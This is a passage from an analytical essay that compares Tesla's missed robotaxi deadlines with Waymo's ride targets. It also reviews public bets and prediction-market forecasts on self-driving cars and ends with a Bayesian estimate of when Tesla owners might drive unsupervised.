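Between June 2016 and October 2026, the due date slipped nine years, from June 2018 to June 2027, an average of 0.87 years per year. A straight line through the first ten promises gives almost the same rate. The rate would be zero if the date had never moved, and one if it had always stayed the same distance away.

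Musk's due date slips by slightly less than a year each year, so extending the line would put its arrival in about 2030 or 2031. This is a poor forecast, because the due date was also less than six months away in July 2020 and July 2023, and Tesla missed it both times.

The calculation also understates the slippage because, as Lambert points out, the promise has shrunk from a car that drives anywhere while its owner sleeps to one that works only inside Tesla's taxi zones.

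Musk's predictions about the size of the service have been no more accurate. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2025 he expected to offer driverless rides to about half the US population by the end of that year. In January 2026 he expected Tesla to be in "dozens of major cities" by December. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) puts the actual number at eight cities, all in Texas and Florida.

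Tesla has done better at predicting single events a few months away. Robotaxi opened in Austin on 22 June 2025, the day Musk had named, though with safety monitors. A Model Y drove itself from the factory to its buyer that month, as promised. In September 2025, Musk said the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. The first rides without them came about three weeks late, but the whole Austin fleet didn't run without them until about August 2026.

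Musk has faced few consequences for missing his predicted dates. Fortune reports that when the head of TED challenged him about his record in April 2022, he replied, "I'm not always right." In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Tesla investors over his earlier predictions, accepting that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Predicting early dates may also help Tesla's share price. Ehsan (2026) says in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that hopes for driverless cars support much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value.

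Ehsan's headline refers to the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026. According to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), Musk also said there that he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, but that its availability would depend on regulators. That condition makes the promise hard to test, because Tesla could say the software works in a country where no one is allowed to use it unsupervised.

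Musk's stated confidence is not much use for forecasting either. In February 2019 he said he was certain that a Tesla would be able to complete whole trips without an intervention that year. If each of the nine promises that have fallen due had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of missing all nine, as Tesla did, would be about one in two million.

### Waymo's targets

Waymo makes fewer public promises, and most of them concern quantities.

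| Set | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and 20,000 cars from Jaguar | A fleet of about 4,500 |
| December 2025 | A million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Between 500,000 and 630,000 |
| February 2026 | Groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities during 2026 | Eight of them open |

Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024. At its average pace since then, it will reach a million a week between mid-2028 and late 2029, depending on its present total. The expected date has therefore slipped by at least a year and a half in the year since Waymo set the target, which is faster than Musk's dates have slipped. But this comparison measures only lateness, not how much each company delivered. Waymo delivered more than half of what it aimed for, while no Tesla owner can yet ride unsupervised.

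Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in 2025 that he tends not to make specific predictions about when Level 5 will arrive, which is the question Musk has most often gotten wrong.

### Christiano's ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with no stake in either company, made a bet with clearer terms. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

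He lost them all. In July 2023 he counted Phoenix as the only city that clearly qualified, with San Francisco close. He wrote that, given the evidence he had in 2016, he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He had consulted three people who worked on self-driving cars, and they thought even 50% was crazy.

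Christiano concluded from this that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than it looked from outside. He decided to give sceptical starting assumptions slightly more weight. He rejected the common view that experts had been wildly optimistic, since most of those he asked had been more doubtful than he was. He also warned against assuming that reliability will hold back every other use of AI as much, because driving depends unusually heavily on never making a mistake in rare situations.

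His dozen lost bets amount to one piece of evidence, because they all depended on the same event. One miss also can't show whether 35% was a better forecast than 10%.

Later in 2023 Christiano made a second forecast, which was much more accurate. His median was about two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, which pointed to early 2026. In late February 2026, Waymo launched in Houston, Orlando and other cities, bringing its total to ten, according to a comment by Daniel Reeves on Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?*.

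By that count, Christiano's forecast was off by only weeks. By a stricter count, it was at least six months too early, because some of the ten cities still had waiting lists. Dallas, for example, didn't open to everyone until August. In mid-2026, Christiano judged that his forecast would come true slightly less than three years after he made it. He also thought self-driving had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but more slowly than he had expected.

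He gave a median of three and a half years, or early 2027, for a harder version in which the service had to cover more than half of each city's commutes. In 2026 he expected this to happen a little before then. That looks doubtful, because Waymo's newer zones cover only 50 to 60 square miles each.

Reaching ten cities took almost ten years from April 2016, about a third longer than the period Christiano bet on. His second forecast was much closer, probably because Waymo was already carrying the public without drivers by then and the remaining work was mostly repetition. Tesla is now at a similar stage with its taxis.

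### Bets that are still open

John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, has bet that Level 5 cars will be on sale or for hire by 1 January 2030. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, bet against him and published the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. The loser gives $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. For Carmack to win, the cars must be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities", meaning any of the ten most populous US cities, and must need no human attention during the trip.

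Waymo already serves several of those ten cities, but its cars are Level 4, so Carmack would lose if the bet ended today. The terms also define Level 5 in two ways. They cite SAE International's standard, which lets a car stop for weather that would stop a skilled human, but Atwood describes Level 5 as driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. A car that stops in an ordinary blizzard could meet SAE's definition but not Atwood's.

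Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of AI companies, has a bet with the forecaster Nathan Young on "the progress of Waymo vs Tesla robotaxis". The closing date is 31 December 2026. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave Marcus a 65.6% chance of winning and Young 26.5%, with the rest on some other result. Only eight volunteers had made a forecast, so one of them could have moved these figures substantially.

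A third wager comes from Long Bets, a site for public bets over many years, and Metaculus' *Long Bets series* takes forecasts on it. The bet is that by 1 January 2037, Tesla will be the first company with a million cars that can drive at Level 4 on over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States. If another company reached that threshold first, the bet would fail even if Tesla reached it a month later. The excluded roads, up to a tenth of the total, could include most of the hardest junctions in the country.

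Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla a 74% chance in June 2026 and 56% by August, with 45 forecasters both times. Little happened in those two months to justify such a large change in a ten-year forecast, so neither figure deserves much weight.

Reeves has kept a dated list of his predictions about Tesla. In April 2025 he wrote that Tesla would not reach Level 4 without lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote assistance, and that the planned Austin launch would most likely not happen. It happened two months later. In December 2025 he amended the first prediction, saying he should have allowed for "another year of AI progress" as an alternative to lidar. He admits that readers should treat the amendment as an excuse.

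According to AGI Friday, he set himself a firmer test in January 2026, saying he would be "officially super wrong" if Tesla achieved camera-only Level 4 by that summer. By August, Tesla was running camera-only taxis without safety monitors in several cities. He was therefore wrong by SAE's definition, because its levels describe what a feature is designed to do. He could reply that he meant cars safe enough for a large service, and that two million miles are too few to establish that. He has also written that he would be surprised if he could not read a book in the driver's seat of a Tesla in 2031.

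Reeves's own experience with FSD has not changed his mind. A later issue of AGI Friday reports that FSD had driven him thousands of miles without a safety-critical intervention. He was "blown away", but he noted that even a lifetime of one person's driving is too little data.

### How well the crowds have done

In May 2021, four months after Musk said he was highly confident, tdevassal (2021) asked Metaculus users in *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* whether this would happen before the end of the year. The 122 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In October 2025, Metaculus users thought Tesla was about as likely as not to operate 400,000 driverless taxis before 2032.

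Crowds have been less accurate about growth. In January 2025, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, thought Waymo would very probably reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but it almost certainly won't.

Forecasters may have made the opposite mistake about Tesla. In March 2026, users of Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, gave a 55% chance that Tesla would offer rides in its autonomous vehicles in five or fewer US metropolitan areas at the end of 2027. Tesla had driverless taxis in six by October 2026, which anyone who had learned only to discount Musk's dates would have failed to predict.

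In May, traders in a Manifold market with 498 participants gave Tesla a 13% chance of providing more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026. Even if all 10 million miles Tesla announced in December were driverless and the average ride was five miles, Tesla would have given 2 million rides, which Waymo gives in about four weeks.

### When the wording decides

That last bet's terms exclude any ride on which someone in the car is monitoring the driving and ready to step in. In the Manifold comments, one participant argued for counting every ride on which nobody intervened, including those in owners' cars. FSD now covers about 15 billion miles a year, or 1.5 billion trips at ten miles each, and the driver never takes over in most of them. Waymo gives perhaps 30 million rides a year. With exactly the same driving, Tesla would therefore lose heavily under the written terms and win overwhelmingly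 if every ride without an intervention counted.

Users of the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Tesla would launch a public driverless taxi service by the end of June 2025. Tesla opened Robotaxi that month, but only to people it had invited. That decided the bet, because under its terms "public" meant open to all Austin residents. One account had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, or roughly $50,000 in all, and stood to lose 86% of it (Fortune, 2025).

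Reeves tried to prevent such disputes in Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025). His rules give 14 answers about waiting lists, fixed routes, Level 3, remote driving and other issues. He had not anticipated a safety monitor in the passenger seat. He eventually decided that a car is supervised if the monitor must watch the road with a finger on a stop button, even if the monitor never presses it. Traders gave Tesla a 9% chance in November 2025, and Manifold showed 11% in April 2026.

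That rule follows the same logic as the distinction between supervised and unsupervised driving. Other judges have been more lenient. Good Judgment Open also asked how many metropolitan areas Tesla would serve with autonomous vehicles at the end of 2025. It resolved the question as "2 or 3", to which its 32 forecasters had given a 57% probability. At that date Tesla's taxis had monitors in Austin and safety drivers in the Bay Area, so under Reeves's rule the right answer would have been none, to which the forecasters had given 8%.

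A few Cybercab sales could make a bet on Tesla's automation level hard to settle. In December 2025 seven traders on Manifold's *What self-driving level SAE will Telsa self-driving be* made Level 3 the favourite for the end of 2026, at 64%. FSD is still Level 2, but Musk has said that Tesla will sell "a few" Cybercabs, which can only drive themselves, in December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Under the market's terms, any publicly available model can count, but its approval is judged across a whole state. Whoever settles the market may therefore have to decide whether a car confined to parts of Austin counts.

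### Overtaking, following, stalling

People who expect Tesla to overtake Waymo argue that it can make cars more cheaply and in greater numbers. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that Americans take over 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, so a mature robotaxi industry would need millions of cars. Tesla already builds over a million cars a year, and if cameras prove sufficient, a Cybercab will cost a fraction of what a Waymo does. Uncharted Territories' *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber* quotes the investor Ramez Naam, who calls it a race between Waymo cutting its hardware costs and Tesla getting its system "to drive sufficiently well". Karpathy also thinks Tesla has the more scalable approach.

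If Tesla's unsupervised mileage really has been doubling every four weeks and continues to, its fleet would pass Waymo's weekly mileage early in 2027. But the same kind of extrapolation produced a wrong forecast for Waymo, of a million rides a week by February 2026. Tesla will also need a good safety record at each new fleet size before it can use its factories to expand further.

Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* sets out Lee's view in 2024 that Tesla was following Waymo at a distance. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, and Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor in January 2026, five years and three months later. Waymo had driven 7.1 million rider-only miles by October 2023. Tesla reached 10 million miles in December 2026, which puts it about three years behind by mileage if all of those miles were unsupervised. Tesla is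 catching up in experience, but its crash rate at this stage may be better or worse than Waymo's was.

The argument that Tesla will stall if it uses only cameras assumes that its failure rate can't fall below some floor. More data and larger models remove errors of judgement, but they can't recover what a camera blinded by low sun never recorded. On this view, Tesla's taxis will do well in small zones and good weather, but their crash rate will stop falling while it is still too high for a large service. Tesla's driverless taxis have disproved the simplest version of the argument, that cameras alone could never support a service without monitors. They have not yet driven far enough to show whether the failure rate has a floor. Tesla would be conceding much of the argument if it added radar or lidar to a future taxi.

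Other people doubt that either company is close to driving everywhere. Karpathy said in 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done", where "done" meant that people no longer need a driving licence. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said the same year that he didn't know whether robotaxis would do more of America's driving than humans within his lifetime. Waymo's retreat from the freeways shows that a new kind of road can stop even a company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Several well-funded rivals, including Uber, Argo and Cruise, gave up before they had a large service.

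This last view is compatible with either of the first two. Tesla could overtake Waymo in rides per week in 2028 while both companies are still decades away from making driving licences unnecessary.

### Combining the record with the trend

Forecasters need both Musk's record and the latest trend, because they will miss a real change when it comes if they rely only on the record, and believe every promise if they rely only on the trend. Bayes' rule combines the two, and can be used, for example, to estimate the chance that Tesla will let owners' cars drive unsupervised inside its zones by the end of June 2027.

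Tesla has kept none of the nine comparable promises that have come due. The rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, that Tesla will keep the next one.

The next step is to adjust the odds for evidence that was missing when the earlier promises failed, namely the driverless taxi service. Improvement in FSD doesn't qualify, because FSD was improving in those years too. Suppose the chance of seeing such a service by now is 90% if Tesla is going to meet its date and 30% if it is going to miss. The service is then three times as likely in the first case, so it triples the odds to 3 to 10, a probability of 23%.

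Both inputs are debatable. The nine misses all happened because the software was not reliable enough, so they may count as only about three independent failures, which would raise the starting probability to 20%. Someone who considers the taxis stronger evidence might multiply the odds by ten instead of three.

| | Starting probability | Taxi evidence triples the odds | Taxi evidence multiplies the odds by ten |
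|---|---|---|---|
| Misses count as nine | 9% | 23% | 50% |
| Misses count as three | 20% | 43% | 71% |

Tripling seems closer to the truth. Tesla could run a growing taxi fleet and still miss its date for owners, because owners' cars raise problems that Tesla's own taxis don't. For example, Tesla's staff now move stuck taxis remotely, but the software that would let owners do this is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Ehsan reports that Musk said giving everyone this ability "would be dangerous". A reasonable estimate is therefore about one in three.

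The same method gives a much lower probability for unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth by the end of 2027, if that means cars actually doing it. Tesla's cars drive unsupervised in parts of two American states, and only nine EU countries have approved even the supervised version. If the chance of seeing such a limited service a year ahead were 5% when the forecast was going to succeed and 90% when it was going to fail, the starting probability of 9% would fall to 0.6%, and the starting 20% to 1.4%.
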